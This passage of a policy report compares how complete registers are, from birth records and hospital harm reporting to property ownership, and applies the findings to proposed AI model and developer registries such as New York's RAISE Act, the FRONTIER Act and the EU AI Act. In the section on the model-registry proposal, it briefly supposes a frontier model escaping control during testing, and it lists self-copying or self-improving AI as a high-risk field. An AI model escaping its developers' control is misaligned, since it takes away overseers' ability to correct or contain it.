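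The UK Government (2026) has since told a parliamentary committee in a letter that people can apply to see trust information from the register, and that it will extend a separate trust register to all overseas trusts holding UK land. The 2023 figures may therefore understate what someone willing to apply can now find out.

### A daily fine or a blocked sale

A fine of 500 dollars a day could reach 50,000 dollars after 100 days, which is a lot for a small company. But an official first has to notice the company and then prove it failed to file on purpose, and FinCEN had said it would not go after honest mistakes. If an owner thinks the chance of being fined is 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty for those 100 days is 5 dollars, hardly enough to justify an hour of paperwork.

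Officials do not need to find an owner to block a sale, because the owner comes to the land registry when selling, and the buyer's lawyer has good reason to check the seller's registration beforehand. An unregistered owner who wants to sell a house for 2 million pounds this year is almost certain to be stopped. The threat is much weaker for a family that plans to live in the house for thirty years, so the missing 10 per cent probably includes many owners who do not expect to sell or borrow against their property soon.

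The UK reached 90 per cent and the United States only 50, but comparing them cannot show how much of the gap is due to the blocked sale, because the two registers differed in other ways. The British register had tens of thousands of registrants, all of whom owned land and many of whom already paid professionals to manage it. The American one had to reach 32.6 million companies, including many that had never heard of it. The British duty also stayed in force after its deadline and carried its own daily fine. New York has also chosen a daily penalty for AI developers, and the American register offers little evidence on how well such a penalty works once a government enforces it.

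Neither penalty does much about uninformative entries. The land registry requires a seller to be registered, but an entry that names only a trustee meets that requirement. An owner who wants to stay anonymous can therefore register through a trust and still sell, so a stronger penalty for not filing may simply produce more such entries. To learn who the owners are, the government would have to require trustees and nominees to name the people they act for, and then check the answers.

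## Medical harm: asking people to report their own failures

Doctors and nurses often do not realise that what happened to a patient is something they should report, whereas a trustee who files an uninformative entry knows who owns the house. If they do realise, reporting may mean admitting that they or a colleague hurt someone, an embarrassment that parents and shopkeepers seldom face. But medical harm usually leaves traces in a patient's records, so independent reviewers can read them later to find events that nobody reported.

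### Drug reactions

Medicines regulators learn about many side effects from spontaneous reports, which health workers send when they suspect a drug has harmed a patient. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 6 per cent had. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 2 to 18 per cent.

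In general practice, median coverage was 20 per cent for serious reactions, based on five studies, compared with 5 per cent for all reactions. In five hospital studies, median coverage was only 5 per cent even for serious reactions. It was 15 per cent in another 19 studies, each of which looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug. The studies' methods differed so much that none of these medians can be taken as the coverage of an actual register.

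Reporting rates for severe reactions vary even more between individual studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites Canadian research on toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions. Such an illness is hard to overlook, so severity alone evidently does not ensure a report. The Australian staff may have taken an unusual interest in these reactions.

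*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* compares the number of reactions in the US Food and Drug Administration's database with the number expected from how much people use each drug. For biological drugs, and for drugs whose effective dose is close to a toxic one, the database held roughly 20 to 33 per cent of the minimum expected number of serious reactions. For some combinations of drug and reaction, the figure was above 100 per cent, as it was for deaths in twelve Brazilian states, so some of the expected totals are probably too low.

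### Harm in hospitals

American hospitals must track harm to patients as a condition of taking part in Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people. To find out how much of this harm hospitals recorded, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) first needed an independent count. Reviewers screened the records of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and physicians then examined the suspicious cases and found 302 harmful events.

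The inspector general then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded the harm events. In HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), hospitals answered for 293 events and had recorded 40, or 14 per cent, although all 189 hospitals had a reporting system. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They had reported every fall, but 1 of 17 cases of harm from catheters. True coverage may have been a little higher, because the hospitals were looking for two-year-old records and may have worried about liability.

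The inspector general repeated the exercise for October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, found that hospitals missed about half of the harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals had definitely recorded 94 (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent, while it was unclear whether they had recorded the other 16 per cent. Hospitals therefore recorded between 35 and 51 per cent of the events.

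TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* describes this as an improvement on 2012. Part of the change may be a real improvement, but the newer study counted events that hospitals had recorded in any surveillance system, while the older one counted only those in incident reporting systems. Hospitals had found 54 per cent of the recorded events by reviewing medical records and 40 per cent through real-time monitoring, such as automated alerts, neither of which depends on a nurse deciding to file a report. The 2025 figures are therefore the better guide to what hospitals now know, and the 2012 figures to what staff report of their own accord. In both studies, hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

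### Not recognising an event, or not reporting it

For each unreported event in the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave the likely reason staff had not reported it. The table groups these reasons by kind of failure.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events (per cent) | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No visible error | 12 | Recognition |
| Expected outcome or side effect | 12 | Recognition |
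| Little harm, or staff put it right | 11 | Recognition |
| Happens often in hospitals | 8 | Recognition |
| Patient had a history of similar events | 4 | Recognition |
| Not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9 | Definition |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5 | Visibility |
| No reason given | 2 | Unclear |
| Staff usually report such events but did not | 25 | Mostly willingness |

Administrators suspected that staff in the last group lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of these events, coverage would have risen from 14 to 38 per cent.

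Better recognition alone would have helped about as much. Staff reported a little over a third of the events they normally regard as reportable. If they had regarded every event as reportable and filed reports at the same rate, they would have reported a little over a third of all events. Either remedy alone would have left more than 60 per cent of the harm unreported.

This division depends on administrators' guesses about staff motives. Administrators may be more comfortable telling an inspector that staff misunderstood than that staff were hiding something, so the share of unwilling staff could be larger than the table suggests. The explanations do not include fear of blame, but a survey of hospital managers is a poor way to detect it.

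The reasons were similar in 2018. TechTarget reports that staff did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications. Another 20 per cent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Recording was not standard practice for 16 per cent (Fierce Healthcare gives 18), and 4 per cent became apparent only after discharge. Hospitals said their systems should have caught just 8 per cent.

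Some doctors would say that staff were right not to report many of these events. ICD10monitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that the inspector general counted well-known side effects as harm. A stroke patient who cannot swallow needs a feeding tube, and some patients with feeding tubes get pneumonia even when staff make no mistakes. A register of mistakes could reasonably leave out such a case, but a hospital that wants to reduce pneumonia needs to count it. The objection also cannot explain why staff failed to report most of the events they normally consider reportable.

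Staff may also not report harm because they expect nothing to come of it. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) distinguishes fear from futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but pointless, and argues that futility explains more of the inspector general's findings. Staff had some grounds for that belief. Of 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. *Reporting Patient Safety Events*, on the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet site, names lack of feedback as a common barrier to reporting.

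Lean Blog's reading stretches futility to include failures of recognition, because a nurse who does not see an infection as harm has not decided that reporting it is pointless. The two can still reinforce each other, since staff who never hear back about catheter infections may come to think of them as normal. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* notes that staff often do not acknowledge harm because it is so routine. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2009 review found both knowledge and attitudes to be strongly related to under-reporting of drug reactions.

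### Making reports compulsory

A legal duty gives staff a reason to report and, if the law is clear, defines what they must report. About half of US states had such a duty for hospitals in 2008. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimates that 60 per cent of harmful events happened in those states, but that only 12 per cent of all events met the states' criteria for reporting. Of the 293 events in the sample, 35 were legally reportable, and hospitals reported 3 of them. Legal coverage was therefore 9 per cent (3 of 35) and real coverage 1 per cent (3 of 293). If hospitals had reported every event the law required, real coverage would still have been only 12 per cent.

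Hospitals could not have reported most of the missing events, because their own systems had not recorded them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers only the 94 events that hospitals did record in 2018, so that explanation does not apply to them. States or Medicare required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and hospitals reported 5. With so few events, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 60 per cent. The inspector general also counted an event as unreported when the hospital did not know whether it had sent a report.

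Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that do not routinely report certain infections, but hospitals reported 4 of the 9 events that Medicare required them to report. They reported only 1 of the 8 that states required them to report, and two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. (Two events fell under both requirements.) Confusion about the criteria contributed to the underreporting. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. AI incident laws could cause similar disputes about what counts.

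Hospitals reported 7 (9 per cent) of the 79 recorded events that they had no legal duty to report. The duty may therefore have increased reporting, but the law tends to cover more serious events, and the count of voluntary reports excludes confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

Since its 2012 report, the inspector general has wanted federal agencies to clarify which events count as harm. It first proposed a list of potentially reportable events, then proposed common definitions in 2025. The agencies agreed both times, but the second recommendation remained open in 2026.

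Nursing homes fail to report many injuries that should be fairly easy to recognise. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must send Medicare an assessment that records any fall with a major injury, such as a broken bone. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared these assessments with hospital bills. Of 42,236 serious falls in a year, homes had failed to report 18,369. Coverage was 57 per cent, which is far higher than for hospital incidents but low for falls that put people in hospital.

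Medicare publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls, which gives homes a reason to hide them. Homes with the lowest published rates had left out almost two-thirds of their serious falls, compared with about one-third at homes with the highest rates. One home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls and had the top rating of five stars. Leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate whether the omission is deliberate or not, so this pattern could come from carelessness as well as concealment.

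Other figures in the same report are harder to explain by deliberate concealment. Homes failed to report 54 per cent of falls among short-stay residents, but 27 per cent among long-stay residents. Only long-stay residents' falls count towards the star rating, so a home protecting its rating would hide those first. Five-star homes left out 45 per cent of falls, about the same as one-star homes, at 43 per cent. The inspector general did not investigate the reasons, but poor record-keeping for residents who stay only a few weeks may be one of them.

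Medicare now plans to supplement nursing homes' reports with hospital bills, which would reveal many falls even if a home had reason not to report them. In Massachusetts, the Betsy Lehman Center (2025) has proposed a state pilot of software that searches electronic medical records for signs of harm. Like Brazil's use of health workers to report deaths, both measures would avoid relying on the people with the least reason to report.

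### Protection from punishment

The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000) recommended compulsory reporting of deaths and serious harm in medicine, and separate voluntary reporting systems. The best-known voluntary system comes from aviation. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

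The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to pass on such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its role in enforcing the rules would discourage people from trusting the system. Anyone in aviation can send in a report, and a NASA analyst removes whatever might identify the sender. With some exceptions, the authorities cannot use a report for discipline, according to the safety group GAJSC (2026). Reporting can also bring immunity from FAA enforcement under certain conditions, as *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains, so pilots who have broken a rule by mistake can protect themselves by reporting it.

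NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports to the system so far, and over 10,000 in a typical month. These reports have led to more than 8,150 safety alerts. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a body that does not punish them, although there are no figures for how many would have reported without that protection.

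The number of reports can't show what share of incidents gets reported, because nobody knows how many incidents happen. 10,000 reports could cover half of the incidents in a month with 20,000, but at most 5 per cent in a month with 200,000. Several people may also report the same event. In a similar programme for charter flights, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events.

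The reports also do not show which incidents are most common. The FAA warns that groups differ in their awareness of the system and their motives for reporting, and that the data should not generally be used to determine trends. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026 and mechanics sent 260, but pilots did not necessarily make eighteen times as many mistakes. A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation regards the recent fall in its own reports as an encouraging sign of safer flying, but it is also watching for "reporting fatigue".

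NASA once tried to count incidents independently by surveying pilots. In answer to one question, 240 pilots recalled 928 landings made while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway. Twenty of them accounted for 497 of these landings, and many answers were round numbers such as 100, 50 or 10, according to a review by the National Academies. The total is a poor denominator because a few exaggerated or mistaken answers could change it considerably.

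Federal law also protects the information that American hospitals send to patient safety organisations, and AHRQ compiles some of it in a national network of databases. AHRQ warns that these voluntary reports cannot show how often harm occurs. Protection helps only people who know they have something to report. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude often realises it, but hospital staff often do not recognise harm.

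## What the five cases have in common, and how to estimate coverage from them

Hospital staff often fail to report harm because they do not recognise it, whereas many shopkeepers who stay off a business register know what they are avoiding. The table compares the conditions registrants faced in each case with the coverage the register reached.

| Case | Cost of filing | Lasting burden | Perceived benefit | Enforcement | Visibility to the registrar | Coverage (per cent) |
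|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births | Small fee or none, often a long trip | Usually none | Certificate, sometimes a grant | Weak | High in clinics, low at home | 77 worldwide |
| Deaths | Small fee or none, and a trip | Usually none, but some families lose a pension | Inheritance or insurance, if there is any | Burial permits in some places | High in hospitals, low at home | 60 to 70 worldwide |
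| Small firms | About 1 to 250 dollars, plus time | Taxes and renewals | Little for most | Few inspections | Low | About 7 in Malawi |
| US company owners | A short form | Updates when details change | None | Threat of daily fines, later withdrawn | Fairly high, since states list companies | About 50 before the exemption |
| Foreign owners of British property | Paperwork, often by a professional | Loss of privacy | Being able to sell | Blocked sales, daily fines | High, since the land registry lists owners | 90 of properties, but 29 with the essential information |
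| Harm in US hospitals | Staff time | Blame | Little, since few reports lead to changes | Weak | Low unless somebody reviews records | 14 in 2008, 35 to 51 in 2018 |

Coverage was lowest among small firms, whose owners expect registration to mean years of payments, and in hospitals, where a report can lead to blame. But the cases differ in nearly every column, so the table alone cannot show which differences matter. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence because a government or researcher changed one condition and kept most of the others the same.

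### Which factors change coverage

Lasting burden is the best-supported cause. In the randomised trial in Malawi, owners received the same free help with two registrations, and most accepted the tax-free certificate but refused the tax number.

The evidence on benefits is nearly as good, and for births it includes more than the South African and Brazilian grants. In Lesotho, officials held public lotteries to decide which half of 96 electoral divisions would join a grant programme for poor families first. Children in the programme needed a birth certificate within six months of enrolling. Lesotho's Ministry of Social Development reports in *The broad range of impacts of the Child Grant Programme in Lesotho* that the programme raised registration among children up to the age of six by 37 percentage points, from a starting level of 14 per cent. Because families could enrol before getting the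 certificate, the rule is less likely to have shut out children without papers.

The lottery makes the programme the likely cause of the increase, but some families may have registered because the money paid for the trip rather than because of the rule. *Evaluation of approaches to strengthen civil registration and vital statistics systems* (Suthar, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), a review of policies in 25 countries, reports that registration also rose in a Zimbabwean trial. Researchers in that trial randomly chose some households for payments that depended partly on applying for birth certificates.

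From August 2018 to July 2020, Fiji offered lower-income parents 1,000 Fijian dollars for registering a birth within a year, half of it immediately and half when the child started school. Linhart, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the timeliness of birth registration in Fiji through a financial incentive*, found that the share of births registered within a year rose from 57 to 93 per cent, and from 39 to 92 per cent among single mothers. After the payments stopped, parents again took much longer to register births. A long-term trend would not explain both the rise and the later delays, though the payments ended during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may also have kept parents away from registry offices.

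The Fijian payments probably sped up registration more than they raised final coverage. By January 2024 the register held at least 95 per cent of the children born in each year from 2016 to 2019, including those born before the payments began. Most of those parents would have registered eventually without them. In an AI register meant to warn other developers of a danger, an early entry may be far more useful than a late one.

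Surveys are weaker evidence on whether benefits increase registration. In Nepal, children whose families receive a child grant are much more likely to be registered, but a child must be registered to get the grant. *Child grant receipt and birth registration in Nepal* could not establish whether the grant or the registration came first. For firms, *Shedding light on the shadows of informality* (Floridi, Demena and Wagner, 2020) pooled 842 estimates from 27 studies. The International Institute of Social Studies' *A meta-analysis of formalization interventions targeted at informal firms* summarises the result as some indication, from a thin evidence base, that greater benefits increase registration. Ulyssea's review, however, ranked enforcement above benefits.

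Fees affected registration more in some cases than in others. Suthar and colleagues report that birth registration in Ontario fell after a 1996 law let municipalities charge for it. Yet removing the fee brought in hardly any firms in Sri Lanka or Belo Horizonte, and probably few newborns in Brazil. These results are compatible if a fee matters mainly when registration has few other consequences. A parent with no urgent use for a certificate may put off paying even a small fee, while a business owner who expects registration to lead to years of tax will not register even if it is free.

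Help with the paperwork also seems to work better when registration doesn't lead to tax. With help, most Malawian firms got a certificate that had no tax attached. In Ghana, where registration leads to tax, Asuming and colleagues found that help raised registration by only 7.2 percentage points. The two programmes differed in other ways, so tax may not explain the whole difference.

Notifying the registrar of an event does not always get it registered either. In Rufiji, Tanzania, local officers began reporting births and deaths to the district registrar by text message. Birth notifications doubled and death notifications rose fivefold, but Suthar and colleagues note that registrations of both fell. They recommend that evaluations report the effect on each step, since a total can hide an improvement in one step and a failure in the next. They also found that 21 of 24 studies reported higher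 registration after a new policy. This probably overstates how often such policies work, because governments have little reason to write up policies that failed.

Most of the evidence on deaths is correlational. In India and rural South Africa, families are less likely to register the death of a small child than that of an adult. In Dakar, deaths more often go unregistered where many people share one registration centre, as *Population perspectives and demographic methods to strengthen CRVS systems* notes. Both findings are consistent with families weighing the benefit of registration against the effort, but the groups being compared also differ in other ways.

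The inspections in Belo Horizonte provide some experimental evidence that enforcement increases registration, although the estimates are imprecise. Expected enforcement may matter too, since American companies kept filing ownership reports while the courts had suspended the requirement to file.

The table ranks the factors by how well the evidence supports them as causes.

| Factor | Best evidence | Support as a cause |
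|---|---|---|
| Lasting burden | Randomised trial in Malawi | Strong |
| Perceived benefit | Randomised trials in Lesotho and Sri Lanka | Strong |
| Effort of filing | Randomised trials in Malawi and Ghana, district comparison in Tanzania | Strong, but the effect is small where taxes follow |
| Enforcement | Randomised inspections in Belo Horizonte | Moderate |
| Recognition | Reviews of hospital records | Moderate: the loss is large, but no trial has tested a remedy |
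| Blame | Comparisons of American counties and of nursing homes | Suggestive |
| Fee alone | Randomised trials in Sri Lanka and Belo Horizonte, Ontario's new charge | Little effect on firms, some on births |

This ranking leaves out the legal definition because its effect can be calculated directly. When the US government exempted domestic companies, almost all the expected ownership reports disappeared without any company breaking the law.

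### From households to AI companies

Some of the findings about households and street traders are a poor guide to frontier AI developers, a handful of rich companies that journalists, investors and governments watch closely. Distance, fees and ignorance of the law should have almost no weight in an estimate for these developers, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford travel costs and fees, and its lawyers will know the law. Ignorance of the law may still matter for a small office that uses AI software somebody else built.

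Hospitals are a closer comparison because they are large, regulated organisations with compliance staff. Yet they reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that the rules required them to report. When HHS OIG asked about the infections missing from a tracking system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, hospitals either believed, wrongly, that the infections did not meet the criteria or could not work out whether they had reported them. In another case, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and staff could not confirm whether they had told the state. An organisation with money and lawyers can still fail to recognise a reportable event or lose track of its own reports.

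Hospital staff treat thousands of patients and can come to see an infection as routine, but a developer trains few frontier models and is unlikely to overlook one. Failures of recognition should therefore matter much less for a register of models than for a register of incidents, where engineers may see an odd output as an ordinary fault.

Blame and lasting burden are likely to matter to rich companies too. An AI company can easily pay a clerk to file a report, but the report may lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Rich registrants also have better ways to limit what they reveal. Many foreign owners of British property had professional advisers and filed on time, but the public still learned only the name of a trustee. With such registrants, uninformative entries may be a bigger problem than missing ones.

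Gaps in the definition are also a problem for AI registries, because a model or incident that the law leaves out is missing from the register however rich or honest its developer is. Well-advised companies may find it easier to stay just outside a legal threshold.

Close attention from outsiders is the best reason to expect higher coverage for AI companies than for hospitals, but it helps only with what outsiders can see. A journalist can notice that a company has released a model, but may never hear of one the company uses only internally.

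### Multiplying four shares

The four-step estimate divides real coverage into four places where an entry can be lost:

real coverage = D × R × F × A

D is the share of what the register is meant to reveal that falls within the legal definition. R is the share of things within the definition that registrants recognise as registrable. F is the share of those that they file, and A is the share of filed entries that are accurate and on time.

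Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen in a year, and that D is 0.5, R is 0.8, and F and A are both 0.9. The law covers 500 of the incidents. Developers recognise 400 of these and file 360, and 324 of the entries are accurate and on time. Real coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32.

Legal coverage in this example is much higher, at 72 per cent, since the register holds 360 of the 500 incidents that the law requires. If only accurate and timely entries count, it falls to 65 per cent, the product of the last three shares. Developers who look only at the incidents they recognised will find that they filed 90 per cent of them. Even if all developers obeyed the law perfectly, the register would hold only half of the incidents that happened.

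The multiplication does not assume the steps are independent, because each share applies only to what is left after the previous step. A common mistake is to use a share measured on a different group. Suppose developers recognise 80 per cent of the incidents within the definition, which are mostly serious, but 40 per cent of the others, making 60 per cent of all incidents. R should still be 0.8, and using 0.6 would lower the estimate from 32 to 24 per cent.

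HHS OIG's figures for October 2018 provide a real example, in which the recognition step comes before the definition step. Of 266 harmful events, hospitals had definitely recorded 94 (35 per cent). The rules required them to report 15 of those 94 (16 per cent), and they reported 5 of the 15 (33 per cent). Multiplying the three shares gives 5 out of 266, or 1.9 per cent. The steps can go in a different order as long as each share is calculated from the events left by the previous step. But in this order the data do not give legal coverage, because nobody counted how many of the unrecorded events the law covered.

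A change in one share may affect the others. In the invented example, a wider law that raised D from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise real coverage to 52 per cent if the other shares stayed the same. But the newly covered incidents would probably be less serious and harder to recognise, so R would fall and the gain would be smaller.

### Values, ranges and judgements

The older registers supply measured values for each step. They differ so widely that no single one can serve as a default.

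| Step | Measured share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Within the definition (D) | 12 of harmful events in US hospitals, under state laws in 2008 |
| Recognised (R) | Nearly 40 of harmful events in US hospitals in 2008 |
| Filed (F) | 90 of foreign-owned British properties; 57 of serious falls in US nursing homes; 33 of reportable events that US hospitals had recorded |
| Accurate and on time (A) | 45 of police killings found in US death records; 32 of British entries on foreign-owned property |

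Some of these shares fit their step only roughly. The British figure of 90 per cent, for example, counts both owners who did not know they had to register and those who knew but did not register. The accuracy figures cover the content of entries but not whether they arrived on time.

Nobody has measured most of these shares for AI, so the estimates for AI registries need rules to keep guesses from being mistaken for data. One rule is to define the denominator of each estimate before assigning any values, because a register meant to reveal every harmful incident will have a much lower D than one meant to reveal only disasters, even under the same law.

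Each of the four shares then needs a low, a central and a high value, with a stated reason and source for each. The mark (J) after a value, as in 0.8 (J), means the value is a judgement. A share borrowed from hospitals or property owners also gets this mark, because the assumption that AI companies will behave the same way is a judgement, even if the original number was measured.

Coverage estimates need a range even when good data exist. Published estimates of the share of the world's deaths that are registered run from 38 per cent for 2015, cited by Suthar and colleagues, to 70 per cent for 2019. The gap probably reflects different definitions and data more than any real change in four years.

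Multiplying the four shares leaves out voluntary entries, such as the 7 events that hospitals reported in 2018 although no rule required them to. Where a register accepts voluntary entries, they have to be added to the total separately, after removing any duplicates.

The low estimate is the product of the four low values, and the high estimate is the product of the four high ones. If the low values in the invented example were 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and the high values 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, real coverage could be anywhere from 12 to 63 per cent. These are outer limits. If each share independently had a one-in-ten chance of being as low as its low value, all four would be that low only once in 10,000 cases. In practice the errors may be related, since anyone who trusts AI companies too much will probably set R, F and A all too high.

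## A registry of frontier models

A register of frontier models should be the easiest of the three AI registries to fill, but American lawmakers have not created one. From 1 January 2027, New York will have a register of the companies that develop these models, and a bill in Congress would set up a similar national one. Neither measure requires companies to name their models. The European Union does require companies to report individual models, and the most detailed proposal for a model registry would too.

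### The proposal to register each model

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments keep a database of every frontier model. Developers would have to file an entry before giving the public access to a model. They would identify the company and describe the model's size, training data, training computation and main uses. They would also report the results of any safety tests, explain how they protect the model from theft, and state whether outsiders can download it. Developers already have most of this information. Officials could not use registration to stop a release, because it would not be a licence.

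A model would have to be registered if it passed any one of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations |
| Training data | 10^14 tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Size | 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in use at one time |
| Training computation, for models linked to a high-risk field | 10^23 operations |

The high-risk fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can copy or improve itself. A model counts as linked to a field if it was trained mainly on data about that field, or if tests show that it makes dangerous work there easier. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024.

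McKernon and colleagues argue that governments already register many other risky products. Chemical companies in the EU must register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, along with safety data. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances must report which ones they hold and who has access, and inspectors check these reports. These comparisons are a good argument that registering AI models would not be unusual, but they don't show how complete an AI registry would be, because McKernon and colleagues do not report how complete any of the older registers are. An inspector can also find an unregistered drum of chemicals more easily than an unregistered model file on a company's servers.

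The comparisons also support earlier registration than the proposal requires. In the United States, companies register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and regulators review nuclear facilities from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals it. They still chose public release as the trigger because earlier registration would cover many experimental models that are never released and would create much more work for developers and officials. Models that a company uses only internally would therefore not be registered.

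Developers often release many versions of a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as a family of eight, and by 2024 at least fifty models could go by that name. Under the proposal, a developer could group similar versions into one family and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20 per cent in size, data or computation; otherwise the developer would only have to give its name.

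If read literally, this rule lets developers double their computation in four releases without a full entry, as long as each release uses 19 per cent more than the one before (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0). Under the proposal, developers would also check and correct their entries twice a year, which should reveal the growth if they do it honestly. A family would close to new models after two years.

McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on developers' customers to make developers register. A business would have to check that any frontier model it used was registered, and the government could fine businesses that didn't. Like Britain's block on property sales, this penalty works without an official having to find the developer first. The proposal also includes fines set as a percentage of turnover, because a fixed fine that a small academic team could pay would mean little to a large company.

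### New York's register of developers

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers have to register. These are developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

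Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of a model is transferred.

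A company could therefore train several new models between renewals without reporting any of them. But the law lets the office that runs the register decide what else the statement must contain, so the office could probably add a question about models without new legislation.

New York opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but there is no published list of all the companies required to file.

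The register's office is part of the Department of Financial Services and is very new. In September it had only just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A small staff may be enough for the register, since one person could check a dozen companies by reading the news.

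Information about models appears separately, in transparency reports that all frontier developers, large or not, must publish. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers can meet this duty with a model card, which many companies already publish with a new model, and can redact trade secrets. Anyone who wants a list of models has to collect these reports from the companies' websites.

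### The bill in Congress and the European duty

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would return to registration, but of developers rather than models. Companies would file a disclosure statement, almost a copy of New York's, with a new official in the Commerce Department and renew it every year. A developer would count as large if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.

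| | 2024 proposal | New York | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Models | Developers | Developers | Models |
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations, or another measure | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Size of company | Any | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion, over three years | Any |
| Penalty for not filing | Percentage of turnover, lost customers | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

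The two American size tests would leave out different companies. A laboratory with $200 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would be left off New York's register but included in the federal one. A laboratory with investor funding but no revenue would be left off both, even if it had trained the most capable model in the country.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action as of early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one cosponsor was still pressing in late August for a committee to take it up in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends in early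 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

If the FRONTIER Act passes, it may displace New York's register. The bill bars states from imposing several kinds of new obligations on AI developers where these relate to catastrophic risk, including registration as a condition of developing a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. Federal registration would begin at least a year after enactment, but the bill sets no such delay for displacing state laws, so the country could have no working register in the meantime.

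Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list will not exactly match the models above the threshold, because a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose the large-scale risks the rule targets, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that does pose them.

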